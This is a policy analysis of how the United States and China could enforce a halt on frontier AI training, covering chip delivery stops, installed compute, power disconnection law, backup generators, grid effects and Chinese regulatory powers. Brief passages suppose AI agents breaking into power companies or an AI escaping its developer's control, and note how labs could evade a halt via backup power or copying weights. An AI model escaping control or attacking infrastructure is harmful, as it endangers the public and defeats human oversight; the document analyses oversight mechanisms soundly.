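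The rule did not require a complete stop. Nvidia could have applied for licences, and shipments to many American-owned buyers would not have needed them. But CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reported that neither Nvidia nor its partners had worked out how to comply. Nvidia had a lot of business to lose. Its Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, although this included some sales to Taiwan and China. Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático* reported that the Wall Street Journal expected shipments to resume once Nvidia had tightened its checks on business partners.

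Nvidia was also under unusual pressure. In the week of the Financial Times report, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, on its trade blacklist. The Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken export rules, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. A supplier under less pressure from Washington might have kept shipping until its lawyers had fully reviewed the rule.

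The Megaspeed case also suggests that chips can keep reaching a customer after the supplier decides to stop selling to it. Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on an internal block list by the summer of 2025. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Business Times, found shipping records for more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips that reached Megaspeed over the next eight months. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that he may not have informed Southeast Asian customers of another decision to block sales, made in October 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*.

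A leak of that size could supply enough chips to train a frontier model. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged a separate group with smuggling 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million. At that price, $800 million would buy about 1,500 servers, or 12,000 chips if each server holds eight, which is roughly the bottom of the range for such training.

Only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on the team that enforces export rules, and they are used to looking for customers with links to China. In a domestic halt they would have to look for American companies buying on behalf of an American lab. Nvidia has promised to require buyers outside the United States, but not domestic buyers, to use software that reports where their servers are. Inspectors would therefore need to visit the large American data centers and compare new equipment with the suppliers' delivery records.

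### What happens to the installed stock

A delivery stop would reduce computing power slowly, because chips already in use would keep running until they failed. Let S be the computing power of the AI chips running in the United States on the day of the order. If deliveries continue, total computing power grows by a factor of g each year and reaches S × gᵗ after t years. If they stop, a fraction f of the remaining chips fails each year, leaving S × (1 − f)ᵗ after t years.

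Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, a starting point for S, estimates that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. Epoch AI's latest growth estimate, from November 2026, is that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the world would have about 42 million H100 equivalents running by the end of 2026. The United States has received 72 per cent of AI computing since 2022, so its share would be about 30 million.

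These numbers are rough. H100-equivalents compare chips by their theoretical maximum speed, which differs from real performance. The American share of new computing has also been rising, and reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data. S may therefore be somewhat higher than 30 million, but a different starting value would not change the proportions.

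The growth factor of 2.6 is lower than some earlier estimates. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, calculated that total capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI reports that each quarter's new capacity has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. If new capacity keeps growing at a constant rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. So 2.6 seems reasonable for the next two years, provided that data centers can get enough electricity.

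The failure rate is harder to estimate, because published figures mostly count interruptions to training rather than chips permanently lost. Meta's Llama 3 training run in 2024 was interrupted 466 times, and the company's engineers attributed 148 of those interruptions to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' memory. That is 220 faults in 54 days, a rate that over a year would equal about 9 per cent of the cluster's chips.

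Nine per cent is almost certainly too high an estimate of permanent losses. Technicians can fix many faults by restarting a machine or replacing a part, and some chips may have had more than one fault. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, on the grounds that AI hardware generally lasts several years and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. But the government could also stop deliveries of spare parts, which would make more of the repairable faults permanent. The table uses 9 per cent to avoid understating the effect of a delivery stop.

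| Computing in the United States, in millions of H100-equivalents | Day of the order | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries continue | 30 | 48 | 78 | 203 |
| Deliveries stop | 30 | 29 | 27 | 25 |
| Deliveries stop, but owners install the chips they already have | 30 | 36 | 34 | 31 |

The last row allows for chips that suppliers have delivered but data centers have not yet switched on. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between sale and use, so its estimate of chips sold by the end of 2025 was one-quarter higher than its estimate of chips running then. If owners installed this backlog, American computing capacity would keep growing for some months after the order and would still be slightly above its starting level two years later.

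After two years, the country would have about eight times as much computing power if deliveries continued as it would if they stopped. Nearly all of that difference comes from the undelivered chips, since failures remove only 5 million H100-equivalents. At an annual loss rate of 3 per cent, which may be closer to the truth, 28 million would remain, and even at 18 per cent, twice the rate in the table, 20 million would. At the table's rate of 9 per cent, the stock would take more than seven years to halve.

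### What the labs could still train

For a frontier lab, a delivery stop would limit the size of future training runs but not interrupt current ones. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It also estimates that Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that site could repeat the Grok 4 run about every three weeks during a delivery stop.

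A delivery stop would make larger training runs difficult. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After two more years of that growth, a run would be 25 times larger and would take about 17 months at the New Carlisle site. A lab might accept that or connect several sites, but either choice would slow its progress. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Two more years of that trend would produce a site about eleven times as powerful as today's largest, but a delivery stop would prevent this unless owners moved chips from other sites.

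Stopping deliveries would constrain an individual lab less than the country as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. They could expand considerably without new chips by outbidding other customers. Much of the remaining computing belongs to Google and Meta, which have their own labs, and some is in clusters too small for frontier training. But a lab with billions of dollars could probably get enough to postpone the effect of a delivery stop by several months, perhaps a year.

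Better algorithms would loosen the limit further. Even at the slowest rate of progress Barnett cites, the same chips could do nine times as much after two years. Chips with built-in licences could let a government reduce the installed stock directly, but the chips now in data centers would have to be replaced or modified first.

Stopping chip deliveries would affect other customers sooner than the AI labs. A university or hospital that needs a new cluster cannot outbid OpenAI, and cloud prices would rise for everyone as demand grew and supply did not. Exempting such buyers would help, but the government would have to ensure they didn't resell the chips or rent them to a lab.

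Chips that American buyers could no longer receive would also become available to the rest of the world. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, worries that sales to China reduce American supply because different Nvidia chips compete for the same manufacturing capacity. By the same logic, stopping American deliveries would free capacity to make chips for other countries. Chinese companies might not get many of them, since Beijing limits their purchases and Washington still controls exports. But data centers in Europe, the Gulf or Southeast Asia could take them, and American labs could rent computing there. Under the November rule, an American lab could also have its own chips delivered to Malaysia without a licence. Commerce would have to withdraw that exemption on the day the domestic stop began, and it could rely on export law to do so.

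## Cutting electric power in the United States

A power cut would affect every chip at a site, regardless of who owns it or when it arrived. But no federal law clearly lets the government disconnect a data center because of the AI it runs, and many data centers can keep computing without the grid. Diesel generators might power a campus for about two days, and on-site gas turbines could keep it running until someone cut off the gas. The authorities can more easily refuse to connect new data centers, but existing ones would keep running.

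### Refusing new connections

In July 2026 New York began a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, and in August Texas paused grid approvals for new data centers. Neither measure stops a lab from training AI in a data center that already has its permits and grid connection.

The New York threshold would also be too high for a halt. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 50 MW can supply roughly 35,000 of them. Together they would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 20 hours.

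Federal officials have mostly tried to connect large loads faster and more safely. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the interstate transmission system, which states and utilities had largely handled until then. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets technical standards for the grid, to write enforceable standards for "computational loads" such as data centers. The first set is due by 31 December, according to PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. Rules on how well data centers must tolerate small disturbances should follow in 2027.

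These standards would not give anyone the power to stop AI training, but they could help officials enforce a halt by showing them where the big sites are, since data centers do not currently have to register with NERC. Hoplamazian (2026) reports in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* that PJM also wants a register of large users that would record whether each one brought its own power supply.

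A long refusal to connect new sites could make a later power cut less effective, because it gives developers a reason to build their own power plants. Federal policy already encourages them to do so. In February 2026, technology companies signed a non-binding pledge to provide their own electricity, according to The National. PJM's proposal would also exempt large users that had brought their own generation from forced cuts during grid emergencies. This makes sense for protecting households from blackouts, but more of the labs' computing would run on power that a utility can't cut off.

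### Who can disconnect a running data center

The local utility can disconnect a data center by opening the circuit breakers at its substation. In most states, however, utilities have a legal duty to serve every customer in their territory on reasonable terms. They can disconnect customers who tamper with equipment, create a danger or fail to pay, usually after written notice. The danger normally has to be something like faulty wiring. A utility would need a new rule, or an order from someone with authority over the utility, to cut off a paying customer for training AI.

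State utility commissions approve the terms of service for most private utilities and could add a ground for disconnection, but this normally requires a public proceeding that takes months. A governor may be able to act faster under state emergency law. Virginia's law, for example, lets the governor restrict or allocate services and other resources in a declared emergency. A state order would apply only in that state, and governors who have courted data centers for their tax revenue may not want to issue one.

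Grid operators such as PJM balance electricity supply and demand from minute to minute. When supply runs short, they can tell utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole grid from failing (load shedding). They have no general authority to select customers for disconnection for other reasons.

Federal regulators have little control over an individual customer's supply. FERC oversees wholesale electricity sales and interstate transmission, and NERC's standards concern reliability. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is an exception because the federal government owns it. TVA generates the power that Memphis's city utility delivers to xAI's data center, and the TVA board approved a large supply for the site in 2024. The president appoints the board members, so he might be able to stop that supply without a new statute, although TVA would still have contracts to honour. Most frontier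 labs get their electricity from companies that the president can't influence in this way.

The federal government's main emergency power is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. It lets the Energy Secretary order "temporary connections of facilities" and the generation, delivery, interchange or transmission of electricity. The Secretary can use it during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes", and does not have to give notice or hold a hearing first. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the section as allowing almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates.

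### The backup-generator orders of 2026

For most of section 202(c)'s history, the government used it to maintain the power supply after hurricanes and during heat waves. The government issued 21 orders under the section between 1977 and 2024, but 61 in the two years up to autumn 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. In January 2026 it began applying the section to data centers.

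On 22 January, as a severe winter storm approached, Wright wrote to grid operators across the country and offered to let them call on their customers' backup generators. PJM applied on 26 January, and Wright signed the order the same day. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06* authorised PJM to direct backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort, just before or during the most serious level of grid emergency. At that level, utilities start cutting off ordinary customers. The order exempted generators that serve a critical need, including those at hospitals, military sites, emergency call centers and water plants. It expired after five days.

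Six other grid operators received similar orders that winter, and the department issued seven more in the summer. It approved several applications within a day. PJM applied for an order on 1 September and received it the same day, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). The October order for PJM, which ran until the 16th, followed unusually warm weather while many power plants were down for maintenance.

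PJM came closest to using this authority in early July, when demand on its grid reached a record. It warned data centers and other large users to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) states that conditions on the evening of 2 July nearly forced PJM to order the switch. PJM has since made this a standing procedure in its operating manual, according to *The Record We Won't Know for Sixty Days* (2026) by the power-industry blogger kilovar1959, but it must still ask the department for authority each time.

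It is unclear how often generators have run under these orders. PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid from Montana to Louisiana, both said in July that they had not used the authority. Bisnow reported that Texas data centers did not have to switch to generators during the January storm. The American Public Power Association (2026) writes that backup generation ran in Florida in February under three federal orders, but the Congressional Research Service still considered the extent of use unclear in October.

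These orders are of limited use for a domestic halt because chips can keep training on backup power. The orders even make this easier by letting the generators run without the usual emissions limits. They do show that the department can deal with dozens of large customers through one grid operator and sign the paperwork within hours, but they give no evidence of how a data center would respond to an order to shut down completely.

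### Could the section justify a disconnection for other reasons?

To justify a halt under section 202(c), a government lawyer would start with the words "other causes" and the Department of Energy's record of finding new uses for the section. In May 2025, the department used it to order the clearing of vegetation around power lines in Puerto Rico. The lawyer could also argue that the department can use an order about the "delivery" of electricity to specify where electricity should not go.

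This argument became much harder to make on 11 September 2026, when the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order that had kept an old coal plant in Michigan open past its planned retirement. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) limits the section to cases where inadequate electricity supply creates a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action. The harm must also require the Energy Department in particular to act, because a state cannot or will not respond in time. The department's own regulations similarly define an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy", according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

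A dangerous training run does not reduce the supply of electricity, and stopping it would leave more power for everyone else, so a court that followed the September ruling would almost certainly reject the order. The powers listed in the section would also be a problem, since they all concern getting electricity to people. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department has not even used the section to make a power plant reduce its output. A coalition of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*, but the states object that the ruling limits what the department can do when the grid is short of power. Even if they win, the section may not cover emergencies unrelated to electricity.

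The president could instead rely on the section's war clause, which does not require a shortage but applies only while the United States is engaged in a war. Any order would still have to be of a kind the section lists. The government used the section 22 times in connection with the Second World War.

Officials might also wait for a heat wave and present a halt as a measure to save electricity. They could then lawfully order data centers off the grid for a few days, but only until the weather cooled. A court that discovered the real motive could set the order aside as a pretext.

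A different part of the Federal Power Act, section 215A, lets the Energy Secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid after the president has declared in writing that a cyberattack or a similar event threatens it. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the Secretary can renew it. This section better fits an emergency in which a lab's AI agents were breaking into power companies, because the government could argue that disconnecting the site that ran them would protect the grid. It could not easily argue this about a model that had attacked nobody.

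Even an unlawful order can stay in force for a long time. The Energy Department issued the Michigan order on 23 May 2025, and the court struck it down almost 16 months later. Until then, the department kept renewing the order and the plant stayed open. The plant's owner went to court only to protect its right to recover the costs from electricity customers. An AI lab would have far more to lose and would immediately ask a judge to suspend a disconnection.

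The utility would also have less legal protection than a cloud company acting under the Defense Production Act. Section 202(c) protects companies that have to break environmental law to obey an order, even if a court later overturns the order. It does not guarantee the same protection against a customer's claim for damages, so a utility might want a court's approval before disconnecting anyone.

### The Texas disconnection law

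Texas has gone further than any federal rule. More than 200 people died there after a winter storm in February 2021, when millions of homes lost power and heating while some industrial sites kept their power. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, is meant to have data centers disconnected before homes. It applies to customers that demand at least 75 MW, which is enough to run about 54,000 H100s.

Large customers that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), orders load shedding. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* describes this equipment as a switch that each new data center must build. The law also lets ERCOT, after reasonable notice, tell large customers with backup generators to use them or reduce their demand in an energy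 emergency.

The switch is the closest thing in American law to a power-off control for AI data centers, but Texas officials can use it only when electricity is short. The Texas legislature could amend the law to add another trigger, and the equipment would already be in place. That would still leave out older sites, such as the first buildings of OpenAI's campus in Abilene, which did not need the switch because they were running in 2025. The switch also cuts only grid power, and the Abilene campus has its own gas power plant.

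The law met resistance even though its purpose was limited. Crusoe, the Abilene developer, raised concerns while the bill was before the legislature. Vance Ginn, a conservative economist who had worked in the first Trump White House, warned that the measure would drive technology companies away from Texas. A proposal to disconnect data centers because of what they compute would presumably meet much stronger opposition.

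### What keeps running after a cut

When the grid supply fails, a traditional data center switches automatically to batteries, which carry the servers for a few minutes. Diesel generators also start automatically, usually within a minute, and take over. If a utility cut off such a data center without warning, the servers would therefore keep running without anyone at the site having to act.

Not every AI site has backup power for its chips. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater data center in Atlanta has no on-site generators or battery systems for its AI chips because the local grid is reliable enough. This saves money, and an interrupted training run can resume from its last checkpoint. The chips at such a site would stop as soon as the utility cut the power.

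Diesel is expensive and bulky, which limits how long a very large site can run on it. A generator burns about 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour, so a 1 GW campus would need about 70,000 gallons an hour. That is about 1.7 million gallons a day, or 210 tanker trucks carrying 8,000 gallons each. Data centers often store enough fuel for one or two days, and few suppliers could keep up deliveries on that scale.

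The government could stop the tankers with an allocation order under the Defense Production Act, although that would have the same legal weakness as an order to withhold computing. The police could also close the road. Either way, the lab would still have the fuel in its tanks and could make it last longer by running fewer chips. Enough fuel for two days at full power would supply a tenth of the campus for nearly three weeks.

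Gas turbines are a bigger obstacle than diesel generators because a pipeline refuels them continuously. xAI installed turbines at its Memphis data center in 2024, when the grid could not yet supply all the power it wanted. But turbines are also easier to stop, since few sites store much gas. Those with no second fuel would stop within minutes of the pipeline or gas utility closing the valve. Closing it would require a separate order, addressed to another company and based on another law. Gas suppliers have contracts and duties to serve, much as electric utilities do.

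Air permits are a slower way to stop a site's generators. Federal rules generally let emergency generators run for as long as a real outage lasts, but state permits may limit their yearly hours or fuel. Officials could argue that a government-ordered cut is not the kind of outage the rules were meant to cover. But a site that breaks its permit usually faces a fine, and its generators keep running in the meantime. xAI ran its turbines in Memphis without an air permit for about a year, arguing that temporary units did not need one, until the county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025.

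Partial backup power could be enough for a site to continue training after its grid supply is cut. A 1 GW campus with generators for a tenth of its demand could power about 70,000 H100s, which is within the range for training a frontier model. They would reach the draft treaty's limit on training compute in about ten hours.

### Why a sudden cut endangers the grid

Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the plants briefly produce too much. Their generators speed up and push the frequency of the current above its normal 60 cycles a second (60 Hz). The voltage near that customer also rises. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause power plants and other customers to disconnect, which can make the imbalance worse.

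Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has had three such events. About 70 data centers left the grid at once on 10 July 2024, and about 40 did on 17 February 2025 (Blunt and Hiller, 2026, *A New Threat to Power Grids*). Each event removed about 1,500 MW of demand.

The third event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service. Protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, and the voltage dipped for only a few cycles, with no real power outage. But the data centers' battery systems treated the dip as a failing supply and disconnected to protect the computers, as kilovar1959 explains in *Three Points on One Interconnection*.

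The first data centers to disconnect removed about 2,970 MW of demand. This raised the voltage enough to cause a second group, with about 1,100 MW of demand, to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, almost 4 per cent. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the voltage disturbance reached from Washington, D.C., to Chicago. Operators reduced the output of power plants and restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious reliability problems.

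A halt that disconnected several campuses at once would produce a similar shock. In July the frequency rose to almost 60.1 Hz after the loss of almost 3,000 MW of load. If the effect grew in proportion, losing 10,000 MW at once would raise it to about 60.3 Hz. That is below the 60.5 Hz that power plants on the eastern grid must be able to tolerate indefinitely, but the calculation ignores the local rise in voltage, which caused the second wave in Virginia. ERCOT has estimated that a sudden loss of about 2,600 MW could push the frequency to 60.4 Hz on Texas's separate and much smaller grid.

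The danger comes from how suddenly demand falls, so the grid operator can avoid most of it by spreading out the cuts. PJM sends power plants new instructions every five minutes. If utilities disconnected 500 MW in each interval, they would take 100 minutes to remove 10,000 MW, and the plants could reduce their output at the same pace. The grid operator, and probably several utilities, would need to know about the halt in advance. That would make the halt harder to keep secret from the labs, but a delay of an hour or two would matter little in a halt meant to last months.

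### A timeline for a 1 GW campus

The table compares three 1 GW campuses, each with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. The first has no backup for its AI chips. The second has diesel generators for the whole site and two days of fuel, and the third can meet its full demand with its own gas turbines. Times are counted from when the utility opens the breakers.

| Time after the cut | No backup | Diesel generators | Gas turbines |
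|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | Chips stop | Batteries carry the chips while the generators start | Chips keep running |
| 10 minutes | Off | Full computing on diesel | Full computing on gas |
| 2 days | Off | Tanks run dry and chips stop, unless tankers arrive | Full computing on gas |
| 30 days | Off | Off, or running with 210 tankers a day | Full computing on gas |

The legal work comes before any power is cut. The Energy Department has signed section 202(c) orders within hours, but those orders helped the companies that received them. A utility asked to disconnect one of its biggest customers on doubtful legal authority could easily spend several days getting legal advice. A governor or commission with clearer authority might get a quicker response.

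In its two days on diesel, the second campus could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a tenth of the computing used to train Grok 4. The delay would therefore rarely let a lab train a new frontier model from scratch, but a run already in its last week might finish. The lab would also have plenty of time to copy its model weights elsewhere and to run any AI agents that had prompted the halt.

At the third campus, cutting off utility power would achieve nothing by itself. The government would also have to cut off the gas supply on the same day, and any backup diesel generators could then run for two days. For sites that generate their own electricity, a power cut is therefore most useful for pressuring an owner who refuses to obey a direct order.

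### Who else loses service

A campus of this size normally has its own substation, so the utility can disconnect it without cutting off nearby homes. The harm falls on whoever uses the computers inside. At a site that serves one lab, that means the lab's staff and customers, but a shared site can have many other users. During the debate over the Texas bill, Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that even a momentary interruption could have significant consequences for governments, law enforcement, hospitals and banks.

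The members of Diorio's group include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which had an interest in defeating the bill, but the concern is fair for a building with many tenants. Hospitals and banks often keep copies of their systems in a second location, though smaller customers may not. The exemptions in the federal backup-generator orders would not protect every tenant, because they depend on what each generator serves, not on who rents the servers. A utility cannot tell which machines in a building belong to a lab and which belong to a hospital.

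The data-center owner can be more selective than the utility, since its electricians can switch off individual halls or rows. This also works when the building is running on batteries or generators, because it disconnects the servers from every source of power. Many computer rooms have an emergency control, intended for fires, that disconnects both the grid and the batteries. The owner would still need to know which machines the lab was using. In a building with several tenants, it should not use the emergency control, because that could cut power to every tenant in the room.

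## China's power over labs, clouds and chip buyers

Chinese regulators have stopped parts of large technology companies' business within a day, and the companies have rarely challenged them in court. No Chinese law explicitly lets an agency stop AI training, so a halt would rely on broad security and emergency laws, or on private instructions that companies treat as binding. If China's top leaders insisted, training at the best-known labs would probably stop within days. Beijing has less control over the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It has also invested so much in AI that deciding on a halt might take far longer than enforcing one.

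### What the statutes allow

The Cybersecurity Law applies to anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, and it defines a network broadly enough to include a cluster of AI chips. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates enforcement. The police and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecommunications, have powers in their own fields.

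These agencies can order a company to suspend its business, close an app or give up its operating licence, but only for certain violations. These include serving users who have not given their real names and failing to remove banned content, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. A lab that neglected its basic security duties would face a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), and the article that sets this fine does not list suspension as a penalty.

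Another provision is more useful for a halt because it does not require a violation. When a network poses a relatively significant security risk, officials at provincial level or above can summon the head of the company, and the company must make the changes they request. The law also lets regulators order operators of critical infrastructure to stop using equipment that has failed or skipped a national security review. If regulators classified a large cloud as critical infrastructure, they could apply this power to chips already installed there.

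The Cybersecurity Law amendments that took effect in January 2026 set out the penalties in more detail but did not change network operators' duties, as Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026) explains. A new article on AI provides for state support for research and computing power and for stronger risk monitoring, but it contains no power to stop a model's development.

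The Data Security Law fits training somewhat better, because it covers the collection, storage, use and processing of data. The state can review any data handling that may affect national security, and its decision is final, according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). The law does not specify what the reviewers may order, but it lets regulators suspend a company's operations if the company refuses to correct security failings or causes serious harm, such as a large data leak. The CAC coordinates the rules for online data, while industry ministries, the police and the state security service each supervise their own areas.

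Only the 2023 measures on generative AI, among these laws, were written for AI, but they would do little to stop training. Seven agencies issued them, including the CAC, MIIT and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency. Regulators can suspend a public AI service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. But the measures exempt companies that develop and use a model without offering it to the public (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The CAC could therefore use them to take a chatbot offline while the lab kept training its next model.

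China's strongest written powers are in the Emergency Response Law, which lawmakers revised in 2024 to fix weaknesses exposed by Covid-19, according to NPC Observer's *Post-Covid Revisions to China's Emergency Response and Border Health Laws* (2024). After a natural disaster, accident or public health emergency, the government in charge may restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. After a public security incident, it may take control of buildings, equipment and electricity supplies in a particular area. These powers are in the final text, which Wei (2024) compares with two earlier drafts.

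County governments respond first to emergencies, and the State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge of the most serious ones. Governments may also requisition equipment and facilities, paying compensation afterwards. The US president has had no such power under the Defense Production Act since 1953.

An AI system that escaped its developer's control and broke into other companies' computers could plausibly count as an accident or a public security incident. Officials would not have to wait for damage, because the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) defines emergencies as events that occur abruptly and cause, or may cause, serious social harm. A lab's gradual progress towards a dangerous model would be harder to present as abrupt. The law also requires officials to choose the measure that interferes least with other people's rights,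 which could favour suspending one training run over closing a data center.

### Instructions that nobody publishes

Chinese officials often get what they want without issuing a formal order. They summon a company's managers for a talk (*yuetan*) or privately tell several companies what to do. On 2 November 2020, regulators summoned Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and the managers of its financial affiliate, Ant Group. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history.

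Companies obey such instructions partly because they will soon need the same officials' approval for something else. A lab that offers a chatbot to the public must submit a security assessment and register its algorithm. Its managers usually live in China, where the authorities can investigate them or stop them from leaving. The state also has a say in how some companies are run. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

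An unpublished instruction lets a government act quickly, since officials do not have to find the right statute or explain their reasons. They can also withdraw it without admitting a mistake. But if the instruction is vague, companies have to guess what officials want. According to the Wall Street Journal, the CAC suggested that the ride-hailing company Didi postpone its 2021 share listing. Didi had no explicit order to wait, so it went ahead. A lab close to finishing an expensive training run would have a similar reason to treat a hint as optional.

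### What a company can contest

On paper, a company can challenge a formal order. It normally has 60 days to ask for administrative reconsideration, or six months to sue. A central ministry reconsiders its own orders, after which the company can go to court or ask the State Council for a final ruling. A lawsuit does not normally suspend the order, though a judge can suspend it if enforcement would cause harm that is hard to repair and a suspension would not damage the public interest.

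By most counts, plaintiffs won fewer than one in ten cases against the government in the years before a 2014 reform, and they have won somewhat more often since. Most of these cases concern land, housing or fines from local governments, so the win rate probably overstates a technology company's chances against a central regulator in a national security case. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, which could give a court another reason to refuse the case. A company that received its order only by phone would struggle to prove there was an order to challenge.

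Large Chinese companies usually don't challenge regulators in court. When the Cyberspace Administration of China fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022, the company publicly accepted the decision and thanked the regulators. An American lab could ask a judge to suspend an order, but a Chinese lab would have to negotiate. A doubtful legal basis would therefore do much less to shorten a long halt in China than in the United States.

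### How quickly companies have acted

The Chinese precedents concerned an app, chip purchases and a chatbot feature, and none involved an order to stop training AI. They are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to regulators than of how a lab would shut down a cluster.

Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a cybersecurity review and stopped the company from registering new users. On 4 July, a Sunday, it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and they did so the same day.

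The CAC had relied on app stores as intermediaries, and they removed Didi's app within hours. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, about 18 months later. But people who already had the app could still order rides, just as labs could keep using the chips they already had if deliveries stopped. On 16 July, officials from seven agencies, including the police and the state security service, moved into Didi's offices to inspect the company. In a halt, officials would need similar access to the labs.

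On 17 September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that week to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Some of the companies had planned to buy tens of thousands and were already testing the chip with server suppliers. They told the suppliers to stop after hearing from the CAC, so the instruction seems to have taken effect within days. The CAC did not publish the instruction, and the report relied on unnamed sources.

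Beijing then backed up the instruction with customs checks. In October, about three weeks after the report of the instruction, the same newspaper reported that customs officers were checking chip shipments at major ports, first for Nvidia's China-specific models and later for advanced chips generally. The checks suggest that officials did not trust buyers to comply on their own, or at least wanted to catch smugglers who had received no instruction.

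In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told to keep out Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved purchases of several hundred thousand H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese officials can apparently impose and reverse a chip ban quickly.

These measures did not affect chips already in use. But in November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had ordered state-funded data centers less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign AI chips they had installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case about projects closer to completion. The order is the nearest Chinese precedent for reducing the number of installed chips, but it applied mostly to data centers that were not yet operating, and its purpose was to help Chinese chip makers such as Huawei.

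China's two largest AI apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, let users create characters with a chosen personality and chat with them. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued rules on AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction, effective from 15 July (Jiang 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). This gave the companies 96 days to prepare.

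They waited for most of that time before telling their users. ByteDance announced on 3 July that the feature in Doubao would end on 15 July. Alibaba announced a day later that Qwen's user-created agents would stop on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026). Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June.

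The rules allowed these characters for adults but required, among other things, safeguards against emotional dependence. Regulators had not yet published detailed standards, and *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to this uncertainty. Doubao told users only that it was adjusting its product's functions, and neither company answered Caixin's questions (*Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules*, 2026). Doing more than the law required was the cautious choice, as it was for Microsoft with Nayara.

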